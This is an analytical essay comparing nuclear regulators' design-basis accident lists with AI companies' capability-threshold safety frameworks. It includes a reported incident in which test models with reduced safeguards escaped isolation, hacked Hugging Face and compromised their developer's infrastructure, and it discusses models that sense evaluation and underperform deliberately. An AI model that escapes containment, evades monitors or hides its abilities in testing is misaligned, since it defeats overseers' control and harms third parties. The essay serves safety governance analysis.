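The committee's most important objection was about defense in depth. The draft guide states that a plant that complies with Part 50 automatically has enough of it. The committee agreed for large water-cooled reactors, but pointed out that the rules on blackout and failure to scram came from operating experience with those plants. New designs have little operating experience, so meeting the same rules might not be enough. Applicants who use NEI 18-04 already have to assess defense in depth separately, and the committee thought other applicants with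 new designs probably should too.

Another part of the package would let owners use PRA to justify some plant changes without prior NRC approval. A change could qualify if it raised core damage frequency by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year, half the lowest limit in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and kept the total below one in 10,000. The owner would also have to preserve defense in depth and safety margins. The committee noted that the draft gave owners little guidance on how to judge those two conditions, which NRC staff currently check. It advised the agency to audit early decisions closely.

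It also warned that such broad, rapid changes could contain contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements might create new weaknesses. Its members had discussed the subjects with NRC staff in closed meetings over the previous six months, but outsiders had only the 46-day public comment period to look for such problems.

### Staffing and independence

Reviewing a frequency estimate takes more expertise than checking whether an applicant has analyzed every accident on a list. The reviewer has to know which data the applicant left out, how a single cause might produce several similar failures, and whether the stated uncertainty is realistic. An error of a factor of two can move an event into another category.

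The NRC was losing people with that knowledge while it rewrote its rules. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that departures were above normal and that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". He feared the remaining staff would eventually have to do more than they could.

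Critics also worried about pressure from outside the agency. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The White House reviewed the proposed rule for 41 days before the NRC published it, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance tracker (2026). Independent criticism of the rule is more important because the NRC wrote it to carry out a presidential order and had an incentive to meet the order's deadline. The White House review does not, however, show that officials weakened the rule.

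Another of the order's rules, finalized in October 2026, lets applicants reuse data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programs. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that it would bypass civilian oversight or lower safety standards. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that the safety requirements had not changed. It also revised the rule's text to make this clearer.

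Some supporters of reform share part of the concern. In January 2026 testimony to Congress, Greenwald (2026), of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, praised the NRC's recent progress and stressed the need to protect regulatory integrity and public trust.

On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule to narrow the work of the ACRS, which the executive order had also demanded. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would no longer regularly review NRC research, and it would lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The commissioners could still ask for its advice, and its chairman welcomed the change. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

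The ACRS spent much of its time on routine license renewals, so a smaller role may suit it. Taking away its power to start a discussion is harder to defend, because the committee raised the problems of molten cores and failed scrams years before the agency acted on them.

### What the accident record can test

The most direct check on risk estimates is to compare them with how often cores have actually melted, but even the observed rate depends on what counts as one accident. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years:

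| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima Daiichi | 3 | Once in 6,700 |
| Reactors destroyed or badly melted in those accidents | 5 | Once in 4,000 |
| The same, plus smaller melts at Fermi 1 near Detroit and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | Once in 2,500 |

All three rates are higher than the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world should have had about one core melt by now. If accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, so three would be surprising but possible. The chance of five or more would be about 0.4%, so five looks like strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

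The second calculation is misleading, however, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. An estimate of how often a serious accident will occur somewhere should count three events, while an estimate of the average risk to a single reactor should count five reactors. In either case, the statistical test has to treat Fukushima as one event.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of plant and accident. Chernobyl's reactor was of a design the NRC never licensed, and many published estimates cover only accidents that start inside the plant, which excludes tsunamis. In the United States, water-cooled reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22% chance of at least one melt by now, so the American record gives little reason to reject that estimate, though it is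 also consistent with a rate several times higher.

Reactors may have become safer since 2011, but there is not yet enough operating experience to confirm it. About 6,500 reactor-years without another core melt give an upper bound on core melt frequency of roughly one per 2,200 reactor-years. Designers of some newer reactors calculate core damage frequencies below one per million reactor-years, which no foreseeable amount of operation could test directly.

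The frequencies of initiating events are easier to check because many of these events happen often. Plants have long records of lost feedwater and failed power lines, which are good evidence for placing such events in the design-basis band. The loss of feedwater that began the accident at Three Mile Island would belong there by a wide margin. The most important frequency in that accident was how often operators would misread the leak and cut back working pumps, which a method that counts only initiating events does not require anyone to estimate.

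## Comparison with AI capability thresholds fixed in advance

Several AI companies also decide in advance which dangers to protect against. Each publishes a list of abilities that would make an AI model dangerous, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, and describes the extra safeguards a model with those abilities needs. The level of ability at which the safeguards are due is a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers with such policies. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

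A design-basis accident is an event that a plant must withstand, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. The harm from that capability depends on who uses the model and how the model behaves. Both the accident and the threshold determine which protections are compulsory and depend on someone having thought of the right dangers.

### Three frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The company uses them roughly as follows:

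1. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and work out the minimum abilities it would need. These abilities define the level.
2. Before releasing a new model outside the company, staff test how close it comes to each level. They give it suitable tools and computing power, because users with bad intentions might do the same.
3. If the model has reached a level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.
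4. An internal governance body decides whether the company can release the model.

Google DeepMind also recommends how securely to protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the company recommends security slightly above the second of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. It recommends the fourth level for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

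If a model has reached none of the listed levels, the company considers its risk acceptable. The NRC reasoned similarly when it generally equated the design-basis list with adequate protection. In both cases, safeguards may not be required against a danger missing from the list.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

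Anthropic has moved further from a fixed list. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the company's first policy linked capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, mostly covers a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. This approach is closer to the NRC's studies of individual plants than to its list of accidents.

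### How the lists have changed

The companies agree on some dangers and have repeatedly changed their minds about others. The table compares OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, and Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, with their current versions:

| Danger | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
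| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes, as an exploratory level |
| Automated AI research | As part of autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escaping human control | As part of autonomy | For research only | As part of autonomy | At a lower "tracked" level |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, and AI News called this the most significant change in the new version. DeepMind defines harmful manipulation as the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations.

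OpenAI and Google DeepMind may agree more about the danger of manipulation than their lists suggest. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks only dangers that are immediate or irreversible, according to the news site The Decoder. Manipulation may often not qualify, because its harm tends to be slow. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other dangers, and it thinks society can defend itself. It treats these as reasons to avoid very expensive security, but still keeps manipulation on its list.

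Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised OpenAI's revision for its clearer categories and attention to newer threats, while others had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks, and warned that OpenAI's own summary of the changes was incomplete.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less choice. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also search for other serious risks from their models. This resembles the systematic search for unlisted accidents that George Apostolakis wanted from the NRC in 2014, although a company can still search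 badly or dismiss what it finds.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said that the document shows how its practices fit the EU code and California law, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion 13 months earlier, and it gave the law as its reason for covering manipulation again.

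### Screening without frequencies

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework adds a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Plausible" serves much the same purpose as "credible" did for the AEC in the 1950s, and neither word is tied to a frequency. Google DeepMind's phrase "main foreseeable paths" also leaves the decision to experts' judgment. Neither company has an equivalent of the NRC's proposed cutoff of one in a million.

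The requirement that a danger be measurable is risky because it may exclude serious dangers that are hard to measure. OpenAI uses "research categories" for dangers that it does not yet understand well or cannot yet test for. In 2025 these included autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, and bypassing safety mechanisms. Studying these dangers is better than ignoring them, but research alone does not protect anyone in the meantime. The AEC made a similar choice after the Ergen report of 1967. It wrote requirements for emergency cooling but did little about what a melted core might do.

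In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung draw on nuclear and aviation safety to propose stating directly how much risk is too much, which would bring AI policy closer to the NRC's numerical approach. For example, a company could decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a deadly attack by more than one in 10,000. They regard such a risk threshold as more principled than a capability threshold but much harder to check. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds.

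The NRC did something similar when it used a core-damage limit as a surrogate for its safety goals. But the NRC could use decades of pump and valve records, while an AI developer would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how many would use the model, and how much it would improve their chances. If all three estimates were ten times too low, the calculated risk would be 1,000 times too low.

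### The margin below a threshold

Google DeepMind gets its margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical level. The alert is meant to warn staff that a model may reach the critical level before their next full assessment. The company calls the gap a safety buffer and says it may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress speeds up.

Suppose a company tests its models every three months and their score on a test of dangerous capability doubles every four months. The score can grow by about 70% between tests, so an alert meant to trigger before the score reaches the threshold must be set no higher than about 60% of it. If the score starts doubling every two months, that limit falls to about 35%. The right margin depends on a forecast of progress, and staff may not learn that the forecast was wrong until the next results arrive.

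When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff can also respond by changing the threshold, if they judge that the model is far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable. This makes sense when the threshold was set too low. But someone under pressure to release a model could do the same to remove an inconvenient warning, so outside reviewers should look closely at such changes.

AI capabilities can also have cliff edges. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If failures are independent and the model cannot retry, it completes the attack about 12% of the time. The completion rate rises to about 36% if the model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to about 82% at 99%. A small improvement on a test of single steps could therefore correspond to a large increase in danger. The AI equivalent of a European stress test would be to examine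 what would happen if evaluators had underestimated a model's capabilities by a given amount, which Google DeepMind's framework does not require.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind also introduced tracked capability levels for significant harm that falls short of severe. These form a middle band somewhat like the one in the NRC's 2026 proposal, with lighter requirements than the main list. However, the NRC's band covers rarer events, while Google DeepMind's covers less capable models and so gives earlier protection, but only against dangers the company already recognizes.

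### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to evaluate their hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a general account of the incident.

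OpenAI had already listed cyberattacks as a danger, but its framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The first model it placed at that level was Astra, on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In July, therefore, the Critical threshold had not triggered stronger protection for models still in development, even though the tests could themselves cause harm, and the Chernobyl accident also began during a safety test.

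OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely internal use of its most advanced models and their largest training runs. It did not monitor every training run or test in which models could use tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). TEPCO's low tsunami estimate similarly limited precautions at Fukushima Daiichi.

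The models also evaded the controls around them, and this part of the incident was closer to the hazards that TEPCO was still studying in 2011. OpenAI listed "bypassing safety mechanisms" as a research category, without the thresholds it applied to cyberattacks, so it knew about the danger but had not finished deciding how to test for it.

Google DeepMind's framework has a related gap. When a model reaches the cyber threshold, the company must reduce the risk of misuse before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. A separate tracked level, for models able to evade basic oversight, partly fills the gap by requiring periodic assessments that include high-risk internal use. In a similar case, this would help only if staff recognized that ability before the dangerous test began.

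### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately paused the use of advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behavior, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

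Some of the new controls closely resemble nuclear safety rules. OpenAI designed its network so that one compromised program or supporting service would not by itself let a model reach the internet or other internal networks. This is effectively the single-failure criterion. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which reduces the chance of a common-cause failure. Google DeepMind describes its security as defense in depth, but its framework has no comparable single-failure rule.

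OpenAI's new monitoring is the closest published counterpart to FLEX because it does not depend on knowing why something went wrong. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. They do this whether the cause is a badly designed reward, a mistaken instruction or something nobody has considered.

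Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof favors caution, as it did in Japan's review of the fault under Tsuruga 2. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a model could keep working for up to about an hour after detection. A fast computer program can do a lot in that time during an intrusion, as plant operators can in the first hour of a blackout.

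According to OpenAI, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It is compulsory when models at least as capable as one called Sol are trained or tested with tools. Since August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level, the monitoring has also covered all other use of Astra with tools.

Part of OpenAI's plan could create a new common cause of failure. The company expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending and attacking models come from similar training, they may share a blind spot, just as two identical circuit breakers can share a manufacturing defect. A monitor that works on a different principle would be a better backup than a second copy of the same monitor.

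Stopping an AI model is in some ways easier than shutting down a reactor, because a model does nothing once staff have stopped every copy, while a reactor still produces decay heat that must be removed. The company loses this advantage if someone has stolen the weights or a copy is running on a computer outside the company's control. Portable equipment can restore a plant's cooling, but a company cannot recall a stolen file, so it has to rely more on prevention.

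OpenAI later extended its plans to earlier stages of a model's life. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI had also promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, but it had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the formal list remains the one from before the incident.

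### Who can add an entry

An AI developer can usually change its list of risk areas without anyone's permission. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and can then add or remove risk areas. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considered the latest version an improvement but found that its governance section was thin, relied too much on internal judgment and offered limited outside accountability. The NRC also relied heavily on expert judgment, but it did not work for the plant owners it licensed. It could order them to address a danger their designs had left out, as it did in 2002 and 2012.

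Developers have begun to involve outsiders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust is meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four independent evaluators access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training.

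These reviewers could play a role like the ACRS's in the dispute over failed scrams. They may notice a danger the company has missed, but the company still decides whether to act. Public reports would at least make their findings harder to ignore. The agreements also followed outside pressure, including a White House accord in which companies promised independent assessments. California sued OpenAI the same week ITPro reported the agreements, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

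A company can also weaken a policy by reorganizing the people who apply it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. This could put assessments closer to the relevant specialists, but it could also leave nobody responsible for dangers that span categories. The Hugging Face incident, for example, combined hacking ability with the evasion of internal controls.

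### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have very little data on how often their safeguards fail, and even the results of many tests are difficult to interpret. Suppose a filter blocks 3,000 harmful requests in a row. If those requests represent future ones well, the developer can be 95% confident that the filter fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. With a million harmful attempts a year, up to 1,000 could still succeed. The true failure rate could be much higher because attackers, unlike the corrosion that weakens a reactor's pipes, look for unusual requests that the testers did not try and share the ones that work.

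*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls nuclear defense in depth a useful example but explains why many specific measures do not transfer well to AI. Duplicate hardware is less relevant to software, failure probabilities are harder to assess, and AI systems can fail in more ways than reactors. These differences are a strong objection to copying nuclear requirements in detail, but a weaker one to borrowing general ideas such as independent layers or checks for shared causes of failure, because those ideas matter more when nobody can list every possible failure.

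Another comparison, *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), starts from the shortage of data and proposes managing the risks of language models with strategies from nuclear safety and other fields that do not require probabilities. The design-basis method arose from a similar shortage. Just as reactor designers assumed a pipe break, a developer could assume that a model will try to escape during a test and design the test accordingly. The lack of failure rates therefore gives AI developers a reason to distrust precise risk estimates, but not to reject the design-basis method.

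An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Equipment qualification has no real equivalent to this problem, because a pump cannot distinguish a test from an accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on weapons risks. A model that hid its abilities could stay below a threshold in testing but exceed it in use, and more tests of the same kind would not necessarily reveal this.

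AI systems also change much faster than power plants. A reactor may run for 40 years or more with the same basic design, so regulators have time to learn from small failures. In less than two years, an AI company can train a model with abilities that no earlier model had, and Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in that time. Rapid revision lets a company add a newly recognized danger within months, whereas the NRC worked on its revised pipe-break rule for years and never adopted it. But frequent changes make it harder to tell whether a company is learning from evidence or lowering its standards.

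OpenAI calls safety cases a long-term goal but thinks they will be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power or aviation, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected complexity. That difficulty makes a safety case weaker evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't by itself justify continuing to train the model while the evidence is weak.

### The case for fixed lists

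The main argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that a company is more likely to make a cautious promise before it has an expensive model ready for release. Without a written threshold, managers can redefine acceptable risk each time a test goes badly. The threshold also gives employees, customers and outside reviewers something specific to check, because they can ask which test the company ran, what the model scored, and whether the promised safeguards were in place.

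OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this argument. The company expanded its monitoring as soon as it thought the model might have reached the Critical level, and kept many projects on hold until they met stricter security requirements. The Hugging Face incident probably contributed to these decisions along with the framework, but the framework had defined dangerous hacking ability before Astra existed.

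Other changes show how much such promises depend on the company's willingness to keep them. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. OpenAI had said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but Fortune reports that it dropped this limit in 2025. A nuclear plant's owner, by contrast, cannot decide to follow an easier version of its license. If an AI company publishes the old and new versions of a written promise, outsiders can see that it has weakened the promise, but this alone does not prevent the company from doing so.

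Competition puts particular pressure on these promises. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider the weak safeguards on other public models when it judges how much risk its own model adds. This is somewhat reasonable, because an attacker who can already use an equally capable model gains little from another. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can set the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them.

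OpenAI has proposed common thresholds for AI developers, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Under the proposal, reported on December 1, 2026, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before moving past each threshold. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The thresholds could change as safety methods improve.

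OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make it harder for a developer to pick a test that suits its own model. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their tools, safeguards and knowledge of hacking or biology. OpenAI would therefore combine it with other evaluations, and developers would still need to agree on which dangers those evaluations should cover.
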